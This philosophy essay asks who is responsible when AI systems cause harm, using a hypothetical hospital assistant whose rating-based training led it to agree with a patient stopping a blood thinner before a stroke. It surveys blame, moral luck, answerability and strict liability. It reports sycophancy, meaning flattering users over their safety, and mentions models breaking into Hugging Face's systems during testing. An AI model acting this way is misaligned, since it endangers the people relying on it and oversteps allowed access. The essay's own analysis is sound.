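Strawson sees resentment as a response to ill will or indifference. We suspend it towards small children and people with severe mental illness, and try to manage, teach or treat them instead. The patient who had the stroke may well resent the assistant, which sounded sympathetic but gave advice that a caring person would not have given. A human adviser who put approval above a patient's safety would show the kind of indifference Strawson meant.

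Some models have written replies that sound malicious rather than indifferent. But these replies may imitate stock villains from the training text, and a novelist who writes a murderer's lines is not threatening anyone. We can identify the novelist as the person who created the murderer, but it is unclear whether a model's characters have any comparable author, and if they don't, there may be nobody to resent.

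Several philosophers say that only a conscious being can be to blame. Courtenage argues that consciousness is not enough, because children and people with dementia are conscious and we often don't hold them responsible. He also argues that it isn't necessary, because we blame a company for dumping sewage in a river although the company itself feels nothing. But this example supports blaming an AI model less than it seems to, because a company has employees who can feel guilty about the river and vote to clean it up, and a model has no such members.

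Blaming a machine may be useful even if the machine doesn't deserve it. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) doubt that blame can give today's AI systems their just deserts, because these systems probably cannot suffer from it. But blame can also start a conversation about what went wrong, register a protest, show solidarity with a victim or end a relationship of trust. Someone who condemns a self-driving car for putting speed above pedestrians' safety does several of these things, even if the car cannot understand the condemnation. Altehenger and Menges add that blaming such a system is hardly unfair to it, since the blame does it no harm.

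Altehenger and Menges compare this to condemning slaveholders who died long ago. Such blame can be worthwhile even though its targets can't hear it, but slaveholders were capable of wrongdoing, so the comparison doesn't show that it makes sense to blame something that wasn't. Altehenger and Menges separate the question of whether blame is worthwhile from whether its target is blameworthy, and claim only that we have some reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh. The patient can therefore sensibly be angry at the assistant in front of the hospital's managers without establishing that it was blameworthy.

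### Punishment and correction

Sparrow doubted that anyone could punish a machine, because he thought punishment must cause suffering. But machines are often easy to correct. The assistant may withdraw a bad answer as soon as the patient objects, and OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. Altehenger and Menges suggest that AI systems could one day learn from blame better than people do, because they aren't weak-willed and needn't respond by blaming someone else.

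The hospital case shows how that can go wrong. A low rating is a mild form of blame, and the deployer trained its assistant to avoid low ratings. But a patient who wanted to hear that stopping was fine had no complaint about the answer until the stroke. Training a system to avoid blame protects patients only when they blame it for the right things.

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) proposes a limited way to hold machines responsible. He starts from how we hold others responsible, rather than from whether a machine has every property of a human agent. We already fine companies even though they can't feel remorse, and we could likewise penalise and retrain a machine to change its behaviour. He concedes that this falls short of the full responsibility we ascribe to people, and that sanctions would be less likely to work on a system more intelligent than we are.

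Tigard's proposal makes good sense as a policy for preventing further harm. It is weaker as an account of responsibility for harm already done, because we can also repair a boiler after it explodes without holding the boiler responsible. When a court fines a company, the managers can read the judgment, understand the court's objection and change the company's rules. When the deployer retrains the assistant, an automatic procedure changes the parameters, and the assistant need not have recognised that anything was wrong. Correction would be better evidence of responsibility if the assistant changed its conduct because someone explained the danger, and kept to the change in later conversations.

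### Moral agency without a mind

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set aside consciousness and free will and judged agents only by what an observer could see at a chosen level of detail. On their account, something counts as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state unprompted, and can change its own operating rules. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within a threshold that the observer sets, and evil if any action crosses it. Floridi's later chapter *Artificial agents and their moral nature* calls this "mind-less morality".

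The assistant's status depends on how much of the system the observer includes. A single running copy responds to patients but does nothing between their messages, and its parameters stay fixed while it answers. The larger system, in which the deployer continually collects ratings and retrains the model, does change its rules. If the threshold is never telling a patient to stop a drug they need, the assistant violates it about 48 times a year. Because one bad action is enough, the assistant would count as evil, and so would almost every doctor.

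On Floridi and Sanders's view, such an agent can be the accountable source of a moral wrong without being responsible for it. This distinction is useful because the hospital group can judge the assistant's conduct unacceptable and switch it off without a theory of its mind, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant deserves blame.

List goes further. He thinks an artificial system is fit to be held responsible if it can make and act on judgements about right and wrong, has the information it needs to make them, and controls its choices. He sees no reason why a machine could never meet these conditions, and argues that well-run companies already meet them. Their ethics committees and compliance departments let us challenge a company's conduct and get a reasoned reply.

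He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representative, is fit to be held responsible. Assets, financial guarantees or insurance might cover fines and compensation.

Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring machines to be moral is too demanding. A diagnostic program might save many lives without being able to reason about ethics, and regulators have other ways to check how well it works. Da Silva also asks who would hold the money. If the developer holds it, he argues, this is ordinary corporate responsibility. If the aim is to compensate patients, a no-fault insurance scheme could do that without pretending that anyone was to blame.

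Da Silva's point about money is hard to answer. A motor insurance policy pays for the damage a car does, and nobody thinks this makes the car responsible. List could reply that an insurer would at least have to be satisfied that an AI system was safe before covering it, but that depends on insurers being willing to cover such systems. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies, while specialist firms are entering the market.

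### Personhood as a legal tool

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and assign as needed, and they would stop asking what an AI system really is. On their view, an AI agent might be able to sign contracts and face sanctions without having the right to vote and without anyone assuming that it is conscious.

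Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then injures someone, there may be nobody to sue. They compare the agent to a ship. When a ship's owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies, maritime law lets the injured party sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the claim.

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) read such cases differently. American courts have heard cases against 422 casks of wine and packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness", but the courts did not think the wine or the powders had done wrong. Suing the object gives the court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown. Alexander and colleagues add that wherever the law has ruled on AI systems, it treats them as objects.

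They also separate two kinds of legal person: corporations, which the law creates and can abolish, and human beings, whom the law recognises and whose basic rights rest on what they are. An AI system could be given the corporate kind of personhood for convenience, but that would not show whether it deserved blame. Leibo and colleagues would not mind, since they think the search for such facts is a distraction. But the patient who asks whether the assistant wronged them is asking about more than convenience. The problem that the ship solves also does not arise here, because the developer, the deployer and the hospital group can all be identified and found.

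### "Training made it what it is"

Even if a future model seemed to recognise reasons and act on them, one could argue that it was not to blame, because it had no say in the training that shaped it. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, hold that robots, as products of engineering, can't have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. Courtenage compares designing a machine to secretly manipulating a person. If someone implants the desires that lead me to hurt you, I seem to have an excuse even though I act on my own desires.

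But nobody chooses what first shapes them. The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues this point with four stories about a man called Plum, who kills someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists intervene in Plum's brain just before the murder to make him reason selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason that way. In the third, a strict upbringing had the same effect. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. In all four stories, Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons. Pereboom finds no difference between one story and the next that could make Plum blameworthy, so he concludes that Plum does not deserve blame even in the ordinary case.

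A trained model most resembles the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed from the start. If Pereboom is right, the model doesn't deserve blame, but neither do the engineers who trained it, because their characters also came from causes they did not choose. His argument therefore can't be used to excuse the model and still blame the engineers. If he is wrong, being shaped by others doesn't excuse the model by itself, and an excuse would have to rest on some other feature of training.

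List observes that parents do a lot to shape their children, yet we don't normally hold them responsible for what those children do as adults. By then the children have had years to question what their parents taught them. Courtenage replies that a machine could examine its design only by using that same design, so it could never escape its design. But people also examine their upbringing with minds that their upbringing formed. A better difference is that adults have lived for some time outside their parents' control, while a developer can rewrite a model's dispositions at any time.

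The comparison with manipulation also fits the hospital case poorly. The people who manipulate Plum want him to be selfish, but the deployer did not want its assistant to agree with patients who were about to endanger themselves, so no one manipulated it into doing that. Courtenage also allows an exception for what he calls "weak design". He imagines a robot that has the general goal of making people happy and must learn for itself how to do so. He accepts that this robot might be free enough to be responsible. An assistant that learned to earn high ratings closely resembles that robot, so the exception may apply to it too.

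None of this makes the assistant blameworthy. An excuse clears someone who can generally be responsible, such as a driver who has a first seizure at the wheel. A puppy that chews a passport doesn't need an excuse, because it isn't the kind of creature we blame. If the assistant lacks the abilities that responsibility requires, it doesn't need an excuse either, and its training is irrelevant. If a model had those abilities, its training alone would not excuse it, just as a strict childhood alone does not excuse an adult.

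### Shielding the makers

A more practical objection is that blaming the model lets its makers escape blame. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents (2008)*, a response to Floridi and Sanders, asked whether an agent could change its own programming so much that its designer was no longer responsible. In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News.

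In principle, one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. If two burglars plan a break-in together, blaming one does not make the other less guilty. List likewise insists that designers, owners and operators remain responsible for their own part even if a machine is responsible too. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine can distract from the real culprit, and that this is sometimes a good reason not to blame it. But they think blaming it can still be right when no human is to blame, or when the culprit is out of reach and the victim needs support at once.

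The objection is stronger for compensation, because money, unlike blame, can run out. Suppose the law made the hospital's assistant a legal person with assets of $500,000 and barred claims against the companies behind it. The patient, whose injury cost $2 million, could recover at most a quarter of that, and the deployer would have bought protection from lawsuits for $500,000. If the law also let the patient sue the deployer, the deployer would not have this protection, so the danger comes from the bar on other claims and not from personhood alone.

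Legal personhood could still change how people behave before any case reaches court. OpenAI's staff missed warning signs when they had only one another to rely on. If a company can describe an injury as the act of a separate legal person, it has another reason not to examine its own decisions, and investigators could stop at the model without examining the company. When an assistant's makers are easy to find, legal personhood offers little benefit to offset that risk.

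### A verdict on the assistant

The hospital's assistant helped to cause the stroke, and the hospital group has good reason to stop using it until someone fixes it. But there is not enough evidence to say that it deserves blame. It usually gives the right advice, which shows some sensitivity to medical reasons. Nothing shows that it recognised the danger to this patient and disregarded it, or that it could have treated the danger as a reason to take more care. If a pharmacist gave the same bad answer, we could ask what she had been thinking and expect her reply to reflect at least some of her actual thinking. We have much less reason to trust the assistant's reply, given the evidence on models' reports about themselves.

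Several findings would make the verdict less secure. Investigators might repeat the patient's question in hundreds of wordings and find that the assistant's answers followed the medical facts however much the patient pleaded. They might find an internal pattern that represented serious harm to the patient, and show that it was active when the assistant gave the bad answer. The verdict would also be less secure if the assistant's account of its reasons for an answer regularly matched what researchers saw inside it, or if it had a lasting memory that let it accept a criticism, explain its mistake and act differently with the next patient without being retrained.

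The internal pattern would be the most troubling discovery, because an assistant that registered the danger and still agreed with the patient would look much more like an indifferent adviser than a faulty instrument. Whether the assistant was responsible would still depend on whether the pattern meant anything to it, and Keshet and the functionalists disagree about that. Even if the assistant were also to blame, the deployer in the original case would be just as negligent for leaving out the message about stopping medicines.

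## Whether people answer for harm without fault

In the altered hospital case, everyone took reasonable care, and there is not enough evidence to blame the assistant. Yet if the hospital group told the patient that the stroke was bad luck and not its concern, most of us would think the group had behaved badly. Philosophers have argued about that reaction since 1976, mostly using the example of a lorry driver.

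### The lorry driver

The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is sober and attentive, his speed is safe and his lorry is in good repair, but the child darts out in front of him. His friends would rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who agreed with them too quickly.

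Williams called what the driver should feel "agent-regret". In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, Sussman distinguishes it from ordinary regret and from remorse. Ordinary regret is a wish that things had gone differently, and anyone can feel it about anything, including a hot summer. Remorse includes the belief that one did wrong and must make amends. Only the person who caused the harm can feel agent-regret, but they need not believe they were at fault.

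Agent-regret also moves people to act. The driver wants to apologise to the family or do something for them, and to do it himself. On Williams's view, a payment from a common insurance fund could not replace the driver's own efforts. Sussman compares this to insulting a student, which would still call for an apology in person even if the head of department issued an official statement.

The deployer's engineer who chose patients' ratings as the objective might well feel agent-regret about the stroke. A company presumably feels nothing, but it can do what agent-regret would move a person to do, such as visit the patient.

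### Four kinds of luck

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Williams's essay, and the two works made moral luck a standard problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the principle at stake the control principle. It holds that we can morally judge people for something only to the extent that it depends on things they control. Under this principle, two people who differ only in things they don't control deserve the same judgement.

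Most people accept in the abstract that people are to blame only for what they can control, but they don't always judge others that way. They blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose shot missed only because the target tripped. The difference is due to resultant luck, or luck in how things turn out, which is one of four kinds of luck Nagel identified.

Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. Nagel's example is a Nazi collaborator who might have led a harmless life if his employer had sent him to Argentina in 1929. The OpenAI staff on call on 27 June had a milder form of it, since a different shift might have received the alert. Constitutive luck is luck in one's character, such as being a coward because of one's genes and upbringing. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determined one's choices. This is the problem of free will, which Pereboom's stories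 about Plum also raise.

If we apply the control principle to all four kinds of luck, we have to ignore the results of an act, then the intention behind it, and finally the character that produced the intention. Nagel wrote that the area of legitimate moral judgement then seems to shrink to an "extensionless point", leaving nothing to judge. So a company that uses the principle to excuse an unlucky result needs a reason not to apply it further, because doing so would excuse careless people too.

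### Two hospital groups with the same assistant

Suppose two hospital groups, Northfield and Southfield, buy the assistant in the same month and ask the deployer the same questions. Each is as large as the original hospital group, so its assistant gives about 48 bad answers a year. If the deployer's fixed message prevents half of the injuries, each group can expect 0.024 serious injuries a year, or about one every 42 years.

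In any year, there is about a 95% chance that neither group has an injured patient and a little under a 5% chance that exactly one does. The chance that both do is about one in 1,800. So if a Northfield patient has a stroke, Southfield has almost certainly had no such injury that year, although its assistant gives the same kind of bad answer just as often. Does Northfield deserve a harsher judgement than Southfield?

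Many philosophers answer that luck changes what we know about people without changing what they deserve. An injury is evidence of carelessness. Suppose half of all hospital groups use the fixed message and half don't, so that they expect 0.024 and 0.048 injuries a year. An investigator who knows only that a group had an injury should estimate the probability that it left out the message as

0.048 ÷ (0.048 + 0.024) = 2/3

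Before the injury, that probability was one half, so it is reasonable to suspect Northfield more than Southfield. But once the records show that Northfield used the message, the injury is no longer evidence that Northfield didn't.

Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that people often infer carelessness from harm. Participants who compared two cases that differed only in their outcome tended to blame both people equally. Participants who read only one case gave more blame when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they believed the person had been more negligent.

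Someone investigating the stroke sees only one case, like the participants who read only one. Imagining Southfield alongside Northfield would help. If Northfield should have tested more, so should Southfield, and an investigator who would criticise only Northfield is probably judging by the result.

This reply explains why observers blame unlucky people more, but it does not explain agent-regret. The lorry driver knows exactly how carefully he was driving and still feels that the death has something to do with him.

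### Wolf's nameless virtue

In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, Wolf (2001) describes two truck drivers who have both put off a brake check, which makes an accident 10% more likely. One kills a child who runs into the road. He has nightmares, can't drive for weeks and feels he must do something for the family. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident the next morning, has his brakes fixed and keeps driving without difficulty.

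Wolf thinks the two drivers deserve equal blame. But she points out that we would be appalled if the first driver reacted like the second, and worried about the second if he reacted like the first. So the amount of blame each driver deserves can't be all that matters.

She explains this by a virtue that has no name. People who have it take somewhat more responsibility for the effects of their actions than an impartial observer would assign to them. For example, a guest who breaks a vase offers to pay for it even if it is unclear whether the guest was at fault. If someone who only saw the vase fall made the same offer, the host might be grateful but puzzled. People can overdo this virtue, as they can other virtues.

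Wolf calls this a virtue for two reasons. It resembles generosity, because it involves giving more than justice requires. It also means accepting that we affect other people by accident as well as on purpose, which Wolf regards as part of psychological health. The drivers she describes are slightly negligent, but she extends the idea to people who are not at fault at all. She thinks agent-regret may be appropriate for them, but guilt is not. In *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, Lane (2025) uses the same virtue to explain why people can rightly feel distress after making the best choice open to them, even though they did nothing wrong.

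On Wolf's view, Northfield and Southfield deserve the same judgement, but Northfield now has something to do that Southfield does not. Some critics reply that if the unlucky driver should blame himself more, there is no good reason to deny that he is more to blame. Wolf can answer that the driver's friends are right to console him by pointing out how limited his fault was, which would be strange if he deserved the extra blame.

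The comparison with generosity is a bigger problem for the patient. Nobody can demand a gift, so on this account the patient may have to hope that Northfield's managers are virtuous. But a patient who asks why the hospital's assistant gave dangerous advice seems to be claiming something the hospital owes. And while psychological health is a reason for an engineer to accept what happened, it is hardly a reason for a company.

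### Whether agent-regret is a mistake

A sceptic would say that Northfield owes nothing of the kind. Hill (2022), in *Pandemic Rule-Breakers, Moral Luck, and Blaming the Blameworthy*, quotes the philosopher Roger Crisp on a similar case. You are backing slowly and carefully out of a neighbour's drive when a toddler comes out of the bushes, and your car kills the child. Crisp thinks you can express deep sorrow, "but there's no need for guilt, blame, or atonement".

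The sceptic can also explain why agent-regret feels appropriate. Perhaps the driver is confusing ordinary regret with remorse. It might even be good that people make this mistake, because a driver who felt nothing special after killing a child may not care enough about other people's lives. Sussman thinks this explanation answers Williams's charge that rejecting agent-regret would be insane. But he concludes that agent-regret is rational, because luck inevitably sets people against one another.

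Crisp is right that the careful driver has no reason to feel guilty. But a careful driver who killed a neighbour's child would wrong the parents by refusing to speak to them afterwards, just as the dog's owners would wrong the postal worker by shutting the door in her face. The parents' complaint would be about how the driver treated them after the accident, and it would not depend on whether agent-regret is rational.

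Hill also warns against treating careless people like the lorry driver, and compares two surgeons who infect their patients by operating with unwashed hands. Igor works in the 1700s, before anyone understands infection, and Barry works in 2021, so only Barry is to blame. A deployer that skipped the $20,000 message about stopping medicines is more like Barry, but it has an obvious motive to claim that, like Igor, it couldn't have known the risk.

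### Strict moral answerability

In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that Williams's example contains a puzzle, which he calls the Lorry Driver Paradox. It consists of three claims that are plausible separately but cannot all be true. One way to put them is:

1. The driver owes the child's family a response, such as an explanation or an apology for his part in the death.
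2. People owe that kind of response only for things they are morally responsible for.
3. The driver is not morally responsible for the death, because he was not at fault.

Crisp would probably reject the first claim. Wolf seems to reject the second, since she thinks people should take responsibility for more than they are responsible for. Kiener rejects the third. *The Scope of Moral Responsibility* (Kent Ethics Seminars, 2022), an announcement of a talk by Kiener, gives the usual grounds for that claim: the driver could not have foreseen the accident, could not have prevented it when it happened, and showed no other flaw in his conduct. Kiener accepts all three points but still holds the driver responsible, in the sense of answerable.

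In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener says that causing or contributing to a harm is enough to make a person answerable for it if that person already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this answerability strict because it does not require fault. The driver is answerable for the death because the driver caused it and everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people. A passer-by who saw the accident can describe it but doesn't have to answer for it, because he did not cause it.

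People answer for harm, in this sense, by giving their reasons for acting as they did. The driver should explain what care he took and acknowledge his part in the death. If everyone agrees that he was careful, he can simply say that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control. Kiener thinks the family may insist on hearing this from him even if they already know it. The answer also doesn't have to be technically detailed, so the deployer could not refuse to answer on the ground that nobody fully understands what happens inside its model.

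Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason "does not evaporate" when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today but did not go now has reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow, making it up to the children in another way or at least apologising. The driver can no longer protect the child, but answering to the family is part of the next best thing he can do, because walking away would disrespect them and so harm them again.

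The two cases differ, however, because the parent did not do what there was reason to do, while the driver took every precaution his duty required. Kiener acknowledges this and replies that the driver failed to achieve the purpose of his precautions. That seems reasonable, because people check their brakes to avoid killing anyone, and they haven't achieved that aim if someone dies anyway. Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of such cases but does not claim to have proved it. In *Strict Moral Liability*, Capes (2019) reaches the related conclusion that strict liability in tort law has a counterpart in morality.

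David Shoemaker disagrees, arguing that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. A harm reflects someone's judgement if they still endorse the reason for the act, or if it makes sense for them to revisit the decision and change how they make such decisions. The lorry driver had no reason to hit a pedestrian and has nothing to change, so Shoemaker concludes that the driver is not answerable.

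Part of this dispute is about the word "answerable". Shoemaker could agree that the driver ought to speak to the family, and Kiener agrees that the driver's judgement was sound. The more important disagreement is over whether the family may demand an answer or only hope for one. In the hospital case, a patient would have a real grievance if Northfield refused to tell them how the assistant was tested, even if the tests were excellent. Kiener's view explains that grievance better than Shoemaker's does.

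His view also lets luck affect what someone must answer for, but not how much they are to blame. Northfield must answer for a stroke and Southfield need not, only because of luck, yet Northfield is no more to blame. Someone can accept this and keep the control principle for blame. Similarly, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman says that a successful murderer is responsible for more things than someone who tries to murder and fails, but is no more blameworthy.

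### Too many people to ask

Many people help build and run an AI system, and most of them have some duty to guard against harm it might do. Kiener lists engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and users. If the system injures someone, many of them will meet his condition. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, the opposite of Matthias's gap.

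Kiener uses an invented crash to show how several people can contribute to one harm. Carol designs a self-driving car's software to speed up on clear roads, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, buys tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. The crash would not have happened if either the software or the tyres had been different. He holds both Carol and Dan answerable for the whole crash, because each helped to cause a single event that can't be divided between them. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and it may be right to ask that person first.

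People do not have to answer for harm they only might have caused. In another version, Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same if his settings had not. Carol is not answerable for that crash, because her system never came into play. Likewise, if Northfield had nearly bought a rival assistant with the same fault, the rival's maker would not have to answer for the stroke, although the developer, the deployer and Northfield all would.

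Kiener thinks this abundance leads to a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical but picking out only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. If 300 people at the three organisations had some part in the assistant and each spoke to the patient for ten minutes, the patient would have to listen for 50 hours.

Kiener's dilemma is less serious when the people involved work for organisations. A company can answer on behalf of its staff, provided that whoever speaks for it knows what happened. Asking the largest contributors first is not arbitrary, and asking Northfield first isn't unjust if the deployer must also answer later. The dilemma is harder to resolve for software written by hundreds of unconnected volunteers, because they have no employer to speak for them.

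Someone could accept all this and still object that a gap remains because nobody is to blame. Kiener replies that a lack of blame is a gap only if we need someone to blame, and that a fair system of answerability might remove that need. If people's answers reveal carelessness, they can still be blamed. But Danaher worried that people will want someone punished anyway. A philosophical argument can't settle whether a good explanation reduces that desire, because that is a question about human psychology.

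### Ways of taking responsibility

The dilemma would be easier to resolve if someone took responsibility for what an autonomous system does, and several philosophers have proposed ways for people to do this.

In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior military commander should have to agree, as a condition of holding the post, to accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do. They compared the commander to a patient who consents to surgery and accepts its risks.

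But blame is appropriate only when someone is at fault. Whether a commander is to blame depends on whether she was careless, not on whether she signed a form accepting blame. Her agreement might give the army a convenient person to punish, which is what people fear from a moral crumple zone.

Kiener therefore replaced blame with answerability. In 2022, he argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm by declaring that they are, before or after it happens, much as they can bind themselves with a promise. Only people involved in developing or using the system can do this. If a stranger claimed responsibility for the patient's stroke, the patient might reasonably find it insulting.

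On Kiener's later view, the volunteers were answerable all along, and by coming forward they allow others to single them out without injustice. This gives him a better reply now to the objection that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. In *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025), Kiener also draws on international law, where a state that waives its immunity lets a court hear a claim that the state could otherwise have blocked.

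In 2022, Trystan Goetze argued that computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility because they are morally entangled with the systems they build, somewhat as parents are with what their children do. This argument applies well to the engineer who chose patients' ratings as the objective, but less well to a Northfield manager, who only bought the assistant.

Luciano Floridi's 2016 concept of "faultless responsibility" covers harm that results from many actions, each of which may be harmless by itself. By default, Floridi would assign full responsibility to everyone in the network whose actions contributed to the harm, whatever they intended. The purpose is to give them all a reason to act differently, so that the network produces better results.

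| Proposal | Who takes responsibility | When | What they take on | Is it optional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champagne and Tonkens | A senior person in charge | Before any harm | Blame and punishment | No, it comes with the post |
| Kiener | Anyone involved in developing or using the system | Before or after the harm | A duty to answer | Usually, though an employer could require it |
| Goetze | Computing professionals | After the harm | A duty to own what their system did | No |
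| Floridi | Everyone whose actions contributed | After the harm | Full responsibility, whatever they intended | No |

Floridi's proposal makes sense if "responsible" means having to help prevent the next injury. If "responsible" meant facing a penalty, the proposal would be harsh, because the clinicians who carefully graded the test conversations would be punished as much as the engineers who chose the objective. Kiener's proposal is probably the most useful to the patient. Northfield's medical director could promise at the first meeting to answer the patient's questions and to get answers from the other two companies. The patient would then have one person to ask, and the director could make this promise without admitting fault.

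### What each organisation owes the patient

The hospital group should speak first, because it offered the assistant and because the patient already knows its staff. Someone senior should say plainly that the assistant agreed with stopping the blood thinner and that this was bad advice. The hospital should also give the patient a copy of the conversation and explain why it chose the product.

The hospital group also has to act quickly, because the fixed message doesn't reach every patient who gets a bad answer. Some of them may still be off a drug they need. It should find those patients and stop the assistant from discussing such questions until someone fixes it.

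The deployer owes the most detailed explanation because it chose the objective and built the program that missed the patient's words. It should explain that patients may have given higher ratings to answers that agreed with them, and describe how it tested the assistant and why the tests didn't reveal the fault. It should also keep the records, correct the training, and help the hospital group search past conversations for similar wording.

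The deployer must tell Southfield as well. Southfield does not have to answer for the stroke, but it would be careless to carry on as before once it knew about the fault.

The developer is furthest from the patient and may have the least to explain. It should say what it knew about the model's tendency to agree with users and what it told the deployer. If the model had this tendency before the deployer trained it, the developer should warn its other customers, some of whom may also be giving medical advice. Any of the three organisations might also offer the patient money, whether or not the law requires it.

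They should also apologise, which is easy to do badly. "We are sorry for everything you have been through" expresses the ordinary regret that any kind stranger could offer, and leaves out the speaker's part in what happened. If a hospital said only this, answered no questions and left the assistant running, its apology to the patient would be empty.

Confessing to carelessness that never happened would be just as wrong, because it would mislead the patient and might get an innocent employee fired. The hospital group could instead say that its assistant gave bad advice, that the patient had a stroke after following it, and that careful tests had not revealed the fault, and then describe what it is changing. The assistant could write the apology in seconds, but someone at the hospital should deliver it and stay to answer the patient's questions.

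## Who should pay when no one is at fault

The stroke cost $2 million, and an apology doesn't pay for any of it. If the developer, the deployer and the hospital group all refuse to pay, the patient and whoever insures or supports them bear the loss. A rule that denies compensation therefore makes them pay.

In the altered hospital case, where everyone took reasonable care, a negligence claim would fail, but a strict liability claim might succeed. The patient would not have to show what the deployer knew, what it should have foreseen or how much testing it should have done. The patient would still have to prove the injury and that the assistant's answer caused it, and some kinds of strict liability also require proof of a defect.

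### Four kinds of strict liability

The modern rule of strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to the English case Rylands v Fletcher (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. Water broke through disused mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but the House of Lords made him pay because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. Strict liability also exists in other areas, for different reasons.

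| Source of the harm | Who pays | What the claimant must prove besides harm and causation | Usual reason for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting | Whoever carries it on | The activity is very dangerous even with care, and uncommon | Care cannot remove the danger |
| Wild animal | Its keeper | The animal belongs to a dangerous species | Keeping a tiger is an unusual choice, and neighbours can do little about it |
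| Employee | The employer | The employee did something wrong in the course of the job | The employer gains from the work and supervises it |
| Defective product | The maker or seller | The product was defective | Customers can rarely prove what went wrong in a factory |

A trained model fits none of these well. American courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. The hospital's assistant probably isn't dangerous enough, since it causes one serious injury in 50 million conversations, and if most hospitals adopted such assistants, it wouldn't be uncommon either. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that courts should drop the second requirement, which oddly exempts a dangerous activity from strict liability once it becomes common.

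The case for calling a model abnormally dangerous is stronger if it can break into computer networks. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could say which abilities count. A model that can attack infrastructure by itself is plainly dangerous, but it is hard to draw the line between that and a model that finds weaknesses in simple code.

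A deployer knows that language models sometimes give bad advice, just as a tiger's keeper knows that tigers bite, even if neither knows when it will happen. But an assistant with a clean record in 5,000 tests seems more like a gentle dog, and traditionally a dog's owner paid for a first bite only if the owner had been careless. California's dog-bite statute removed that condition, and a legislature could do the same for AI medical assistants without deciding that they are like tigers.

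An employer pays for harm an employee causes only if the employee did something wrong. A court might apply this rule to an assistant that answers questions about medicines, because it does some of a pharmacist's work. The court would then have to ask whether a human who gave the same answer would have been negligent. Ramakrishnan describes a model that tells someone a poisonous mushroom is edible. A court might call the answer negligent if the model made it up. But if the model relied on a faulty database, it may have acted as a reasonable person would, and the claim could fail even though the developer supplied the database.

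Product liability looks more promising, since companies sell assistants much as they sell other products. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American courts developed it because injured people struggled to prove that manufacturers were negligent. Liability is still strict for manufacturing defects, such as one contaminated bottle in a clean batch. For designs and warnings, the law has moved back towards negligence, and the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate.

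The assistant's flaw is in every copy, so it would count as a design defect. The patient would have to describe a better design, perhaps an assistant trained on doctors' ratings instead of patients'. If the deployer could have built that at a reasonable cost, it was arguably careless not to, and if it couldn't, the claim probably fails. Strict product liability is meant to apply even when no one was careless, so it helps the patient less here than one might expect.

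Ramakrishnan adds that product liability covers only products that a company has sold or distributed. Hugging Face might therefore struggle to use it against OpenAI, because OpenAI was testing its models internally when they broke into Hugging Face. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes keeping strict or product liability for AI that works as a limited tool, and examining people's conduct more closely where a person and an AI system have planned something together. The hospital's assistant, which gave one bad answer to one question, is closer to a limited tool.

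### Shavell's argument about activity

The economic case for strict liability doesn't depend on finding the right comparison. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) separates two decisions, how carefully to do something and how much of it to do. A driver who obeys every rule may still hit a pedestrian, and the more she drives, the more likely that becomes. If she has to pay only when she is negligent, she can ignore that risk when deciding whether to drive, whereas paying for every injury she causes gives her a reason to consider whether the trip is worth it.

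In Shavell's model, the total benefit to society, W, is

W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Here x is the level of care, y is the amount of the activity, a is the benefit to the person doing it after the cost of care, and l is the expected harm per unit of activity. Under strict liability, that person pays for the harm, so their own gain equals W and their best choice is also the best overall. Under negligence, someone who takes due care keeps a(x, y) and can ignore the expected harm.

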